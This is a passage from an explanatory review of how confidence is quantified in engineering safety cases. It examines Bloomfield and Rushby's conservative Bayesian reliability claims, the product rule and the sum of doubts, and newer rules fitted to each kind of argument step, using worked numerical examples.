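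Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result as "well above" the 90% minimum once the experience exceeds a tenth of the total. That description seems generous for a gain of 2.9 percentage points, although the chance of failure falls by more than a quarter, from 10% to 7.1%. The worst case rises to 97.4% if the past and future demands are equal in number, and to 99.6% if the system has already handled ten times as many demands as remain.

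The method is pessimistic only about the question the assessor asked, so each new question needs its own worst case. If a faulty system would fail once in 3,800 demands, the 1,000 successes raise her confidence that the software has no faults from 90% to about 92%. She can't quote 92% as a cautious figure, because her confidence would stay at 90% if faulty systems almost never failed.

### Building up experience in stages

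Test flights make up far less than a tenth of an aircraft type's total flights. By 2019, the Airbus A320 series had made more than 150 million flights, while a manufacturer might complete only about 1,000 test flights before certification.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when regulators certify a new aircraft type, they need enough confidence for the first six months or so, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than a prediction for the whole life of the fleet. If those months pass without a critical failure, the extra experience supports a prediction for the next six months, with a larger fleet. The manufacturer can repeat this for as long as there are no critical failures.

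In the worked example, 1,000 flights support a prediction up to 10,000, which then supports one up to 100,000, and so on for five stages, up to 100 million. Each stage has at worst a 92.9% chance of success, and multiplying the five chances together gives 69%. That is too pessimistic, because each stage's worst case assumes a different fault. In the first stage the fault causes a failure once in about 3,800 flights, and in the second once in about 38,000, but no system can have both failure rates. The chance of getting through all five stages never falls below the original 90%.

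A 7.1% chance of a critical failure in the next stage is still a high risk to ask passengers to accept. Smaller stages would reduce it. After 1,000 flights without failure, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 100 is about 0.4%. Dividing the same 100 million flights into more stages gives the regulator more opportunities to stop them, but doesn't remove a hidden fault.

The argument also depends on what people do when something fails. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, under plausible assumptions, even if the repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying. For this to work, failures must be reported promptly and investigated honestly. Bloomfield and Rushby don't regard the fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes as a refutation because, they say, Boeing had not followed established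 safety requirements and official oversight was weak. That may be right, but an assessor who relies on experience gained in stages must then trust the company and its regulator as well as the software.

### After the first failure

The 2013 method gives no useful prediction once the software has failed. A failure proves that the software has a fault, so the 90% probability that it is fault-free falls to zero. The assessor has not estimated how often faulty software fails, and in the worst case it fails almost every time. The predicted chance of surviving future demands therefore drops to zero, even if the failure came after a million successes.

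Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to this situation. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and states how likely she thinks each range is. The calculation then finds the worst-case distribution of her beliefs within those ranges, given the successes and failures so far.

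Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the software is fault-free, 99% sure that its failure probability is at most one in a million, and 99.9% sure that it is at most one in 100,000. The software then fails once. As it goes on to handle more demands successfully, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands climbs towards a ceiling of 90.5%. If her two limits had been one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 instead, the ceiling would be 0.0045%. She therefore has to consider how bad a faulty system might be, even if she thinks a fault is unlikely.

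Salako and Muhammad also show what this caution costs. In one example, the developers want to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely can make a full Bayesian calculation. A more cautious colleague accepts only three probabilities from that belief: for failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. They need the following numbers of demands in total:

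| Failures observed | Full belief | Three ranges, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The cautious assessor needs five to ten times as much testing because she won't commit herself to the details. That much testing may be reasonable for a protection system that testers can exercise quickly, but it would be prohibitive where each demand is an expensive trial.

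All these calculations assume that the demands are independent. Salako and Muhammad note that software failures are often correlated in practice, and that earlier work found even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. A prediction that is conservative about the failure rate may therefore still be too optimistic because it assumes the tests are independent.

### Where the 90% would come from

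In the worked example, the prediction depends far more on *c* than on the 1,000 successful demands. If the assessor had begun with 50% confidence that the software was fault-free, the same experience would support a worst-case prediction of only 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the method needs prior confidence above 90% to give useful results.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to justify such a figure. The developers might have used the same process for a series of similar products that turned out to be fault-free. Or they might know roughly how many faults their software contains before verification and what share of them verification catches.

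Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives an idea of how long a record the first approach would need. If an observer starts with no opinion of a development method, and it succeeds on all of its first *n* projects, its chance of succeeding on the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successes in a row would give 90%.

Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumptions behind the formula optimistic. The new product has to resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Successes are also hard to count, because a product that ran for years without failing may still have had a fault that nothing triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore let the assessor make the slightly weaker claim that the software is either fault-free or so close to it that failures are extremely rare.

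Nobody has shown that confidence obtained in this way predicts how software will behave. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test every step from the confidence a standard provides to the prediction of failure-free operation. They recognized that the usual evidence is missing because good safety-critical software is not expected to reveal faults after development or to fail in use, which leaves little to measure.

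The other possible source of the 90% is a calculation from the safety case itself. But the small doubts in a large argument add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby leave the final figure to human judgement. A failure rate inside the claim can then have a careful statistical argument behind it and still depend on an external probability that someone has estimated informally.

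## How far the two standard propagation rules understate confidence, and why

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier reports use two formulas, the product rule and the sum of doubts, to propagate confidence up an argument. Both give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument, even when the assessor is almost sure of every piece of evidence.

Both rules apply to a step that needs all its premises (its subclaims and its side-claim) to be true. Take a step with one subclaim S and one side-claim W. If the step is valid, the claim is true whenever W and S are both true, so the assessor can use the probability of "W and S" as her confidence in the claim. By the laws of probability:

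P(W and S) = P(W) × P(S given W)

If the two premises are independent, P(S given W) is the same as P(S), and this becomes the product rule:

confidence in the claim = confidence in W × confidence in S

With more premises, she multiplies more numbers together.

Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the product rule for premises that aren't independent. They argue that every claim in a sound case is true, so an assessor judges S in a context where W is true, and her figure for S is really P(S given W). This works only if she puts the premises in some order and judges each one given only those before it. Suppose there is a 90% probability that W and S are both true, and otherwise both are false. She should enter 90% for W and 100% for S given W, which gives the correct product of 90%. If she instead judges each premise on the assumption that the rest of the case is true, she will enter 100% for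 both and get 100%.

The sum of doubts doesn't require any of this. The premises let the claim down if W is false or S is false, and the probability of that is:

P(W false or S false) = P(W false) + P(S false) − P(both false)

The last term depends on how the premises are related, which the assessor may not know. But it can't be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper limit on her doubt:

doubt in the claim ≤ doubt in W + doubt in S

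For *n* premises, the same limit in terms of confidence is:

confidence in the claim ≥ (sum of the confidences) − (*n* − 1)

If the right-hand side is negative, the limit is zero. Mathematicians call this limit the Fréchet lower bound for a conjunction, a statement that several things are all true. A conjunction also has an upper bound, the probability of its least probable part. If six premises have 90% confidence each, the probability that all six are true can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 40% if no two of them can be false together, and 90% if they are always either all true or all false. The product rule gives 53%.

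### The same limit in logic

In logic, the sum of doubts is a theorem about valid arguments with uncertain premises. Adams and Levine define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false, which is what doubt means here. They state that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes in 1966 and adds that the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. No tighter limit is therefore possible without more information about the premises.

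Adams found a tighter limit for arguments that don't need every premise. The encyclopedia has an example with four premises, which could be read as a small safety case:

- The test equipment works (doubt 1/11).
- The first test shows that the valve closes (doubt 2/11).
- The second test shows that the valve closes (doubt 2/11).
- The manual is up to date (doubt 4/11).

The conclusion is that the equipment works and at least one of the tests shows that the valve closes. Adding up all the doubts limits the doubt about this conclusion to 9/11, which is almost useless. The manual is irrelevant to the conclusion, and leaving it out reduces the limit to 5/11. Adams's refinement also halves the weight of each test, because the argument fails only if both tests do, and this reduces the limit to 3/11.

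When an author adds a second test to a safety case as a backup, the standard rules count the doubt about both tests in full, so the calculated confidence falls. This is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby later proposed different rules for different kinds of step.

### Four levels at 99%

The two rules nearly agree when doubts are small. If *n* premises each have doubt *d*, the product rule gives:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ = 1 − *nd* + ½*n*(*n* − 1)*d*² − …

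The sum of doubts gives just 1 − *nd*, so the difference is mostly the term in *d*². For six premises, it is about 0.15 percentage points when the doubts are 1% and 13 points when they are 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report includes these results for a single step:

| Premises | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 subclaim and a side-claim, each 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 subclaim and a side-claim, each 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
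| 3 subclaims and a side-claim, each 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 subclaims and a side-claim, each 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 subclaims and a side-claim, each 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5 subclaims at 0.95 and a side-claim at 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 5 subclaims and a side-claim, each 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

They conclude that a step with many subclaims requires strong confidence in all of them, and similar confidence in each.

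Even 99% isn't enough when steps are stacked on top of one another. Three subclaims and a side-claim at 0.99 give 0.96 for the claim above. Bloomfield and Rushby then use four such claims as the premises of another step, and repeat this until the argument has four levels:

| Levels | Leaves | Confidence, product rule | Doubt, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
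| 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.07 | 1 |

(They round at every level. Without rounding, the last two products are 0.53 and 0.08.) The doubts at the fourth level add up to 2.56, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the sum of doubts leaves no confidence.

The 2.56 is still the number of false leaves the assessor should expect on average if each of 256 leaves has a 1% chance of being false, however the leaves depend on one another. By her own figures, she should not expect the argument to be completely correct.

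Barrett and colleagues warn that real arguments are large enough for this to matter. Diemert and Weber counted the nodes in six published assurance cases and found between 54 and 165 pieces of evidence, averaging 110. If an argument needed 110 pieces and an assessor were 99% confident in each, the product rule would give 33% confidence in the top claim and the sum of doubts would give zero. To get 95% from either rule, the assessor would need about 99.95% confidence in every piece.

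### Only the leaves count

The product rule multiplies the confidences in a claim's premises to get the confidence in the claim. Applied at every level, it makes confidence in the top claim the product of the confidences in all the leaves. The sum of doubts likewise adds up the doubts at the leaves. Under the product rule, sixteen leaves at 99% give 85% whether the author arranges them in two careful levels or lists them under the top claim in one large step. Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use partly because the argument's structure doesn't affect the result.

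Adding a leaf can't raise the result unless the assessor also raises her other figures. Suppose she adds an independent review, in which she has 97% confidence, to the argument with sixteen leaves. The result falls from 85% to 83%. The review may also have made her more confident in the other evidence, and raising each original leaf from 99% to 99.2% would make up the loss. But the formula doesn't include this adjustment, so unless she makes it herself, the company gets a lower figure because it had its work checked.

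Leaves that appear more than once cause a further problem. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that an argument may establish a claim in one place and use it in many others. Their example is a formula that divides by *y*, which makes sense only if *y* isn't zero. If an assessor is 90% sure of such a claim and five branches rely on it, multiplying the probabilities up the diagram counts her doubt five times and gives 59%, although the probability that the claim is true is still 90%. She should therefore count each distinct leaf once, but a program that works through the diagram branch by branch may not do that.

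### Mistakes that come in groups

The product rule ignores dependence between premises, and mistakes in a safety case often have a common cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the team worked carefully, making each of the 256 leaves 99.9% likely to be true, and a 10% chance that it worked carelessly, making each leaf only 90.9% likely to be true. Overall, each leaf still has a probability of 99%. But the chance that all 256 are true is about 70%, rather than the 8% given by the product rule, because most of the mistakes would occur together in the careless case.

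Dependence therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't fully explain the understatement. Even if the leaves were independent, 8% would be the probability that all of them are true, and the top claim may be true even when some are false.

### A false premise under a true claim

The full formula for confidence in a claim has two parts:

P(claim) = P(claim given all premises true) × P(all premises true) + P(claim given some premise false) × P(some premise false)

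If the step is valid, the first factor is 1, so the first part is the probability that all the premises are true. By dropping the second part, both rules treat the claim as false whenever any premise is false, even though a valid argument can have a false premise and a true conclusion.

As in the example of the incomplete hazard list, the missing number is the chance that the system is safe even if a premise is false. The table shows how this chance affects confidence in the four-level argument's conclusion when the probability that all the premises are true is 0.07.

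| Chance that the claim is true if some premise is false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

An assessor can therefore accept 0.07 as her confidence that the argument contains no false premise and still be 99% sure that the system is safe.

Whether 99% is reasonable depends on what the false premises are likely to be. A leaf may be false because someone forgot to sign a review, or because the emergency brake doesn't work. Suppose each of the 256 leaves has a 1% chance of being false, and a false leaf has some chance *h* of making the top claim false, all independently. Confidence in the top claim is then:

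(1 − 0.01 × *h*)²⁵⁶

This gives 8%, as before, if every false leaf is fatal, 77% if one in ten is, and 97% if one in a hundred is.

This is the noisy-AND formula from Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method, with *h* as the weight of each leaf and no leakage. The product rule is the special case in which every weight is 1. In Diemert's weather example, with 70% and 90% confidence in the two supports, the product rule gives 63%, while his weights give 84% with zero leakage.

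Safety cases don't normally specify how much each premise matters, so someone has to estimate *h*. The standard rules avoid the need for an estimate by assuming the worst case, which gives a cautious regulator a minimum level of confidence that doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts the system.

A high estimate for the missing number also needs a justification. An assessor who would be 99% sure that a system is safe even if its safety case had a false premise might be relying on the other 255 leaves, most of which would still support the claim. Or she might just trust the company. The company shouldn't be able to use that trust to make up for weak evidence.

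Philosophers have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which each reason rests on another without end. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, start from a debate between Clarence Irving Lewis and Hans Reichenbach and apply the full formula to such chains. Suppose each claim in a chain is 99% likely if the claim below it is true and 50% likely if it is false. Multiplying 0.99 by itself gives 37% after a hundred links and approaches zero as the chain grows. With the full formula, confidence approaches about 98% instead.

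Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations" because the bottom of the chain matters less as the chain grows. This would be odd in a safety case, because the top claim would have 98% confidence even if the evidence at the bottom were worthless. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the 50% that the assessor granted at every link. The standard rules leave out the second part of the formula, but an assessor who fills it in generously can get a figure that hardly depends on the evidence.

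### Adjusting the result by hand

The 2024 report allows the assessor to multiply the combined confidence in the premises by a factor *f*, to reflect how well the author has justified the step. Under the full formula, *f* can be greater than 1 because the claim may be true even if a premise is false, but it can be less than 1 only if the assessor doubts that the premises guarantee the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want to use a low factor for large steps, such as the one at Level D of the aviation guidelines, even when they count these steps as deductive. This is inconsistent, because if the premises guarantee the claim, the claim can't be less probable than the premises taken together. An assessor who wants a low factor doubts the step, and should state that doubt in the side-claim, where a reviewer can find it.

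The 2024 report also says that a reasonable estimate is expected to lie between the results of the two rules, which for the four-level argument would be between 0 and 0.07. But it also says that such calculations "severely underestimate" the true values for aircraft, which implies that a reasonable estimate could be well above both results.

### Why aircraft are safer than the calculation suggests

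Bloomfield and Rushby ask why modern aircraft have such a good safety record when these rules would give so little confidence in them. One of their answers is that generic rules don't account for how aircraft systems work. A flight-control computer reads its sensors and adjusts the controls many times a second. If a rare fault spoils one calculation, the next few can correct the effect, as they would for a gust of wind. The system also has duplicate components that vote or average their results, which often hides small defects. These features make *h* in the formula low.

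There are exceptions, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 that suffered a serious upset in flight because of a "small" defect.

Their other answer is that assessors are too pessimistic beforehand, and that experience would justify more confidence in the individual steps. In that case, confidence in the leaves should be above 99%.

The safety record can't show whether few leaves are false or few false leaves matter. If 1% of leaves are false and 1% of false leaves make the top claim false, each leaf has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the top claim false. The chance is the same if only one leaf in 10,000 is false but every false leaf makes the top claim false. In both cases, the top claim of an argument with 256 leaves has a 97% chance of being true, which would fit a good record.

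The difference matters when applying the lesson elsewhere. If aircraft are safe because their design tolerates mistakes, their record doesn't justify confidence in a system without that tolerance. If they are safe because engineers have become very good at collecting evidence, a new industry can't assume its own evidence is as good. Either way, the record is a good reason not to read 0.07 as the probability that an aircraft is safe. It is weaker evidence about how to correct that figure, partly because Bloomfield and Rushby don't calculate such a probability for any actual aircraft.

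### The author who expects mistakes

In philosophy, the preface paradox concerns an author who has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She knows that readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

The assessor with 256 leaves is in the same position. She believes each leaf but expects two or three of them to be false. This is consistent as long as she sticks to probabilities, since she can give 99% to each leaf and 8% to all of them together. But if she has to judge soundness as yes or no, she may be tempted to round 99% up to "true". She then accepts every leaf and so has to accept the top claim, even though she thinks it very likely that at least one leaf is false.

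Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that joining separately reasonable conclusions into one is unreliable when the reasoning is uncertain, but he partly rehabilitates the practice as a "lossy" rule. The product rule and the sum of doubts are two ways to quantify such a loss. They are a useful check on a verdict of soundness because a case can pass every separate judgement and still contain substantial total doubt.

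The comparison with a book is imperfect. A history book with three wrong dates is still good, but a safety case exists to support one conclusion, so its readers need to know which three leaf claims are false.

### When the rules give too much confidence

Philosophers usually discuss the preface paradox alongside the lottery paradox, in which the product rule gives too high a figure. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. The product rule gives a 37% chance that every ticket loses, but the true chance is zero. The sum of doubts gives the correct figure, because a thousand doubts of 0.1% add up to 100%.

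The product rule fails here because the doubts exclude one another. If one ticket wins, no other can. The same can happen in a safety case. Suppose a company knew of ten dangerous weaknesses in a system but had the money to repair only nine. An assessor who doesn't know which one it left unrepaired is 90% sure of each repair. The product rule gives a 35% chance that the company repaired all ten, but the true chance is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives the product as a minimum for confidence in the claim, but it isn't a reliable minimum when doubts exclude one another.

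Both rules combine the figures at the leaves cautiously but don't correct them, so they give too much confidence if those figures are too high. An assessor who enters 99% for each of six premises gets 94% from either rule. If the right figure was 90%, the results should have been 53% and 40%.

The rules can also overstate confidence if the step isn't valid, because the first factor in the full formula is then less than 1. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because each of its three components is safe, and gets 96% from the product rule. If there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous even when all three components are safe, the first term of the formula falls to 77%. Even if the system were certain to be safe whenever a premise was false, the total would be only 81%.

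For steps with a known gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported side-claim, "something missing here". Strictly, this side-claim should have zero confidence, which would reduce confidence in the top claim to zero as well. That isn't much help to someone still working on the argument, so their prototype software lets the user change the figure by hand. When a defeater challenges a claim, the user can set confidence in that claim to zero, reduce it, or leave it alone, in which case a known doubt has no effect on the result.

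Neither rule can account for a doubt that nobody has written down. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct. The paper applies this to the possible dangers of particle physics experiments and argues that it matters most when the estimated risk is very low. The chance that the argument is wrong can then matter more than the estimate itself, as in the earlier calculation of overall risk.

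This reasoning still permits dropping a pencil, although some people object that it would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that even a dropped pencil won't cause a disaster. People have dropped a great many pencils without disaster, so the chance of one is tiny even if the argument for dropping them is wrong. The developer of a new kind of system usually has no such experience to rely on.

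## Whether rules fitted to each kind of argument step do better

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby expected a reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the product rule and the sum of doubts. In December 2025 they stopped recommending either rule for general use, and they now call both "of limited utility". The abstract of their revised report, posted in March 2026, describes the same new method.

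Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an argument step can have several subclaims for different reasons. One subclaim may deal with fire and another with flood, or both may deal with the same danger by different means. The logical check is the same for both kinds of step, because a sound argument needs every subclaim to be true. But a second line of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, and the product rule lowers it. They therefore check the logic as before, then choose a formula that suits the reasoning in the step.

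The calculation for one step has three factors:

confidence in the claim = combined confidence in the subclaims × strength of the inference × confidence in the side-claim

For example, a developer may argue that a program has no unreachable code because the tests exercised enough of the program. (Unreachable code might be a leftover debugging routine that a fault could activate.) The side-claim is that the developer measured test coverage on the object code, the version that the machine runs. If an assessor has 80% confidence in the test coverage, 95% in the inference and 90% in the side-claim, her confidence in the claim is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 68%. The factor for the inference is 1 by default, and here she has lowered it to 0.95. The new rules cover how to calculate the first factor when a step has more than one subclaim.

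### Covering the concerns

Bloomfield and Rushby start from all the scenarios that fit what the assessor knows about the system. A concern is a scenario in which the claim is false. In their diagrams the concerns are small circles inside a rectangle, and each subclaim is a coloured patch that covers the concerns it eliminates. Confidence in the claim is the total area that the patches cover, so the calculation depends on how they overlap:

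- **Diverse evidence.** Testing and static analysis look for the same fault in different ways, so their patches overlap only by chance. Doubt in the claim is the product of the doubts in the subclaims.
- **Separate partitions.** Each subclaim deals with its own part of the rectangle, such as one hazard. Confidence is the average of the confidences, weighted by the size of each part.
- **Nested evidence.** One patch lies entirely inside another and adds nothing. Confidence is the maximum of the confidences.
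- **Steps that build on each other.** Here the claim needs every subclaim, and each depends on the ones before it. Confidence is a conditional chain: the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for the nested case, except as a cautious limit when an assessor can't show that two lines of evidence are independent.

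### Seven results from three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules on a step with three subclaims, to which the assessor assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The last column of this table adds the remaining doubt.

| Rule | Confidence in the claim | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Product rule | 0.612 | 0.388 |
| Conditional chain | 0.761 | 0.239 |
| Plain average | 0.85 | 0.15 |
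| Weighted average | 0.865 | 0.135 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The chain needs two more inputs, 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first and 0.95 for the third given both. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (The printed sum for the weighted average swaps the second and third confidences and would give 0.86. The published 0.865 is right for the original order.)

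The doubt at the bottom of the table is 150 times smaller than the doubt at the top, although the evidence is the same. Raising all three inputs to 0.95 through better evidence would bring the product rule's result only to 0.857, whereas switching to the product of doubts brings it to 0.997 with no further work on the system. A company that wants a good figure therefore has an incentive to describe its subclaims as diverse.

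If the three subclaims have these probabilities, the laws of probability imply that the chance that all of them are true must lie between 0.55 and 0.80, and the chance that at least one is true between 0.90 and 1. The first three rules give results in the lower range and suit claims that need every subclaim to be true. The maximum and the product of doubts give results in the upper range and suit claims for which any one subclaim is enough.

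The two averages fall in the gap between these ranges, so they can't be right for either kind of claim. They suit a different situation, in which exactly one of several cases will arise and the assessor doesn't know which.

### Testing and static analysis together

In its simplest form, the product of doubts gives a sensible result. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that testing rules out unreachable code and 90% confident that static analysis does. Her doubts are 5% and 10%, their product is 0.5%, and her confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

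This relies on the two techniques failing independently, which is the subject of the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that she is 90% confident in the side-claim and multiply:

0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 0.895

They take this to show that diversity "adds little" when confidence in the side-claim is low. But the result is lower than the 95% she would have had from testing alone, and even slightly lower than the 90% from static analysis. A second line of evidence can lower confidence, as Littlewood and Wright found, but only if it gives the assessor a reason for suspicion, and this example contains none.

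As with the incomplete hazard list, multiplying by 90% treats the claim as false whenever the side-claim is false. But if they aren't independent, she still has the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby show elsewhere in the same report that confidence from two such subclaims can't be lower than the confidence from the stronger one, however the two depend on each other. Their 89.5% is below that limit.

They don't calculate what happens if the assessor falls back on the better single source, but it is easy to do. With 90% probability the techniques are independent and she has 99.5% confidence. With 10% probability they aren't, and she has at least the 95% from testing, provided that her confidence in testing doesn't itself depend on the answer:

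0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99

This fallback calculation gives about 99% confidence instead of 89.5%. Adding static analysis never lowers the figure under the fallback, whereas under the published rule it does unless she is at least 95.5% confident of independence. Bloomfield and Rushby already use a calculation of this form for overall risk, and could use it for side-claims too.

Multiplication is still reasonable for some side-claims. If the developers ran both techniques on the wrong version of the program, neither result supports the claim, and the argument has no other support. An assessor therefore has to work out what would be left of the argument if the side-claim were false, which a single formula can't determine.

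### How much the independence is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the product of doubts is less accurate when the subclaims aren't independent, especially when confidence in each is low. If an assessor is 49% confident in each of two subclaims, the rule gives 74% confidence in the claim they support, but the true figure could be from 49% to 98%. If the assessor is 95% confident in one subclaim and 90% in the other, the range is only 95% to 100%.

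That is less reassuring than it looks, because the doubt could be 5% instead of 0.5%. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a source file is missing from the project's build list, so that neither the tests nor the static analysis cover it. If the techniques are otherwise independent and the assessor's overall figures stay at 95% and 90%, the chance that both fail is about 2.2%. This shared weakness makes the doubt more than four times as large and accounts for nearly all of it. Assumptions about dependence will usually matter a great deal for diverse evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different ones to see how much.

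The rule can also count the same confidence twice. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in evidence as the probability of the claim given that evidence, which includes whatever confidence the assessor had beforehand. If she was already 90% sure that the program had no unreachable code, and was still 90% sure after static analysis alone, the analysis added no information. Her confidence after both techniques should be the 95% she gets from testing, but the product of doubts gives 99.5%.

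If she began at 50%, and the two results are independent given whether the code is there, Bayes' theorem gives 99.4%. So the rule works well for someone who starts out undecided, but it gives too high a figure for someone who already trusts the developers, as assessors of safety-critical software often do. She could avoid this by taking 95% to mean the chance that the testing argument works, leaving aside her earlier opinion of the program. Then 99.5% is the chance that at least one of the two arguments works.

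### Averaging over hazards

For separate partitions, Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two hazards, which might be fire and flood at a chemical plant. A split over hazards has to cover them in combination as well as singly, as Bloomfield and Rushby had already said in 2024, so there are three parts:

| Part | Share of the risk | Confidence in the subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alone | 60% | 90% |
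| Flood alone | 30% | 95% |
| Both together, and anything else | 10% | 80% |

The weighted average is 90.5%. With 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete, the result is 89.6%.

Suppose the top claim is that the plant's safety system copes with fire, flood and both together. This claim needs all three subclaims, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them, which is 80%, and the average of 90.5% is too high. If the doubts about the subclaims are independent, the top claim is 68.4% probable.

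But the average is exactly right for the claim that the system will cope with the next emergency, provided that each weight is the probability of that kind of emergency. The next emergency will be a fire alone, a flood alone or both together. These possibilities exclude one another, so the assessor can multiply the probability of each by her confidence that the system will cope with it, and add the results.

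The difference shows up with repeated use. Suppose the design either always copes with a given kind of emergency or always fails, and that the three doubts are independent.

| Number of emergencies | Chance that the system copes with all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% |
| 10 | 74.5% |
| 100 | 68.4% |

With one emergency, the system may never face the case it handles worst. After a hundred, every case has almost certainly come up, and the answer is the same as the product rule's. A safety case usually covers a system's whole life, so the last row is more relevant than the first.

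Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend the average for claims split by operating condition or by component of a larger system. Operating conditions can exclude one another at any given moment, since an aircraft is either in the air or on the ground, but the aircraft flies with all its components at once. If a fault in any one component would be dangerous, the average is too high from the first flight.

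### The old rule in a new form

The weighted average is similar to the sum of doubts, because it can also be calculated by adding doubts, each multiplied by its weight. In the hazard example, the chance that the next emergency is a fire and the system fails to cope is 60% of 10%, or 6%. The corresponding figures for the other two parts are 1.5% and 2%. These add up to 9.5%, so the weighted average is 90.5%.

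The new rule gives a higher result because its inputs mean something different, not because its arithmetic is less cautious. In the new rule, 80% is confidence that the system would cope *if* both hazards occurred together. Bloomfield and Rushby specify that each confidence is relative to its own partition, but an assessor who writes 80% beside a subclaim could easily mean that the subclaim is 80% likely to be true. Anyone who then applies the weights will count only a tenth of her doubt.

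Bloomfield and Rushby let the weights represent shares of the concerns or of the risks, depending on the claim. Risk combines likelihood with harm, so a rare but disastrous hazard can have a large share of the risk and a tiny share of the probability. Averaging by risk gives the share of the risk that the developers have dealt with, which is useful but isn't the probability that the claim is true.

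Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use the average where it doesn't fit. In their example of testing, the claim that the software is correct rests on a correct specification (99%), a correct test oracle (92%) and passing the tests (97%), and they average these to get 96%. The three don't exclude one another, and the argument relies on all of them. The chance that all three are true is at most 92%. The software could still be correct if the oracle was bad, so its chance of being correct could be 96%, but the average doesn't measure that chance. They acknowledge that the subclaims depend on one another, and then replace the calculation with the Bayesian network described earlier.

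In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that confidence is a "weakest link" phenomenon. That fits a claim that needs all its subclaims, but averaging doesn't, because high confidence in some subclaims can offset low confidence in another.

### Subclaim or side-claim

In the new method, the side-claim has much more influence than any one subclaim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developers have eliminated each of two hazards, but only 60% confident that the list of hazards is complete. If the author writes completeness as a side-claim, the result is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the author writes it as a third subclaim of equal weight, the result is the average of the three, or 80%.

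Changing a step's label can raise confidence by 26 percentage points in the new method, but makes no difference under the product rule, which multiplies everything. The correct label is fairly clear here, since a complete list isn't one of several possible cases. It may be less clear for other steps, and the calculation won't show that a label is wrong.

The side-claims also determine how far confidence falls in a large argument when steps average their subclaims. The earlier four-level example had three subclaims and a side-claim in every step, and 256 leaves at 99%. The product rule gives about 8% at the top. If every step instead averages its three subclaims and multiplies the result by the side-claim, the top claim gets 85%. Without the side-claims, it would stay at 99% however many levels there were. The 85% figure looks much closer to the confidence people have in well-built systems,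 but it is a better estimate only if the steps divide the claim into cases that exclude one another. If the top claim needs every leaf and the leaves are independent, the product rule's 8% is correct.

### When one subclaim is enough

An assessor therefore has to know whether each subclaim would be enough by itself or whether the claim needs them all. Other methods require her to specify this explicitly. In Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method, as Diemert and Weber describe it, she chooses between "noisy-AND" and "noisy-OR" for every step. A method by Idmessaoud and colleagues offers four choices, including a hybrid of the two.

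In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) choose the rule according to the purpose of the step. If the step divides a complicated claim into parts, all the parts are required. If it offers alternative arguments, any one is enough. If it uses several pieces of evidence to reinforce the same claim, the researchers pool the evidence using the subjective logic described earlier. They would therefore multiply the figures in the hazard example, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby average them.

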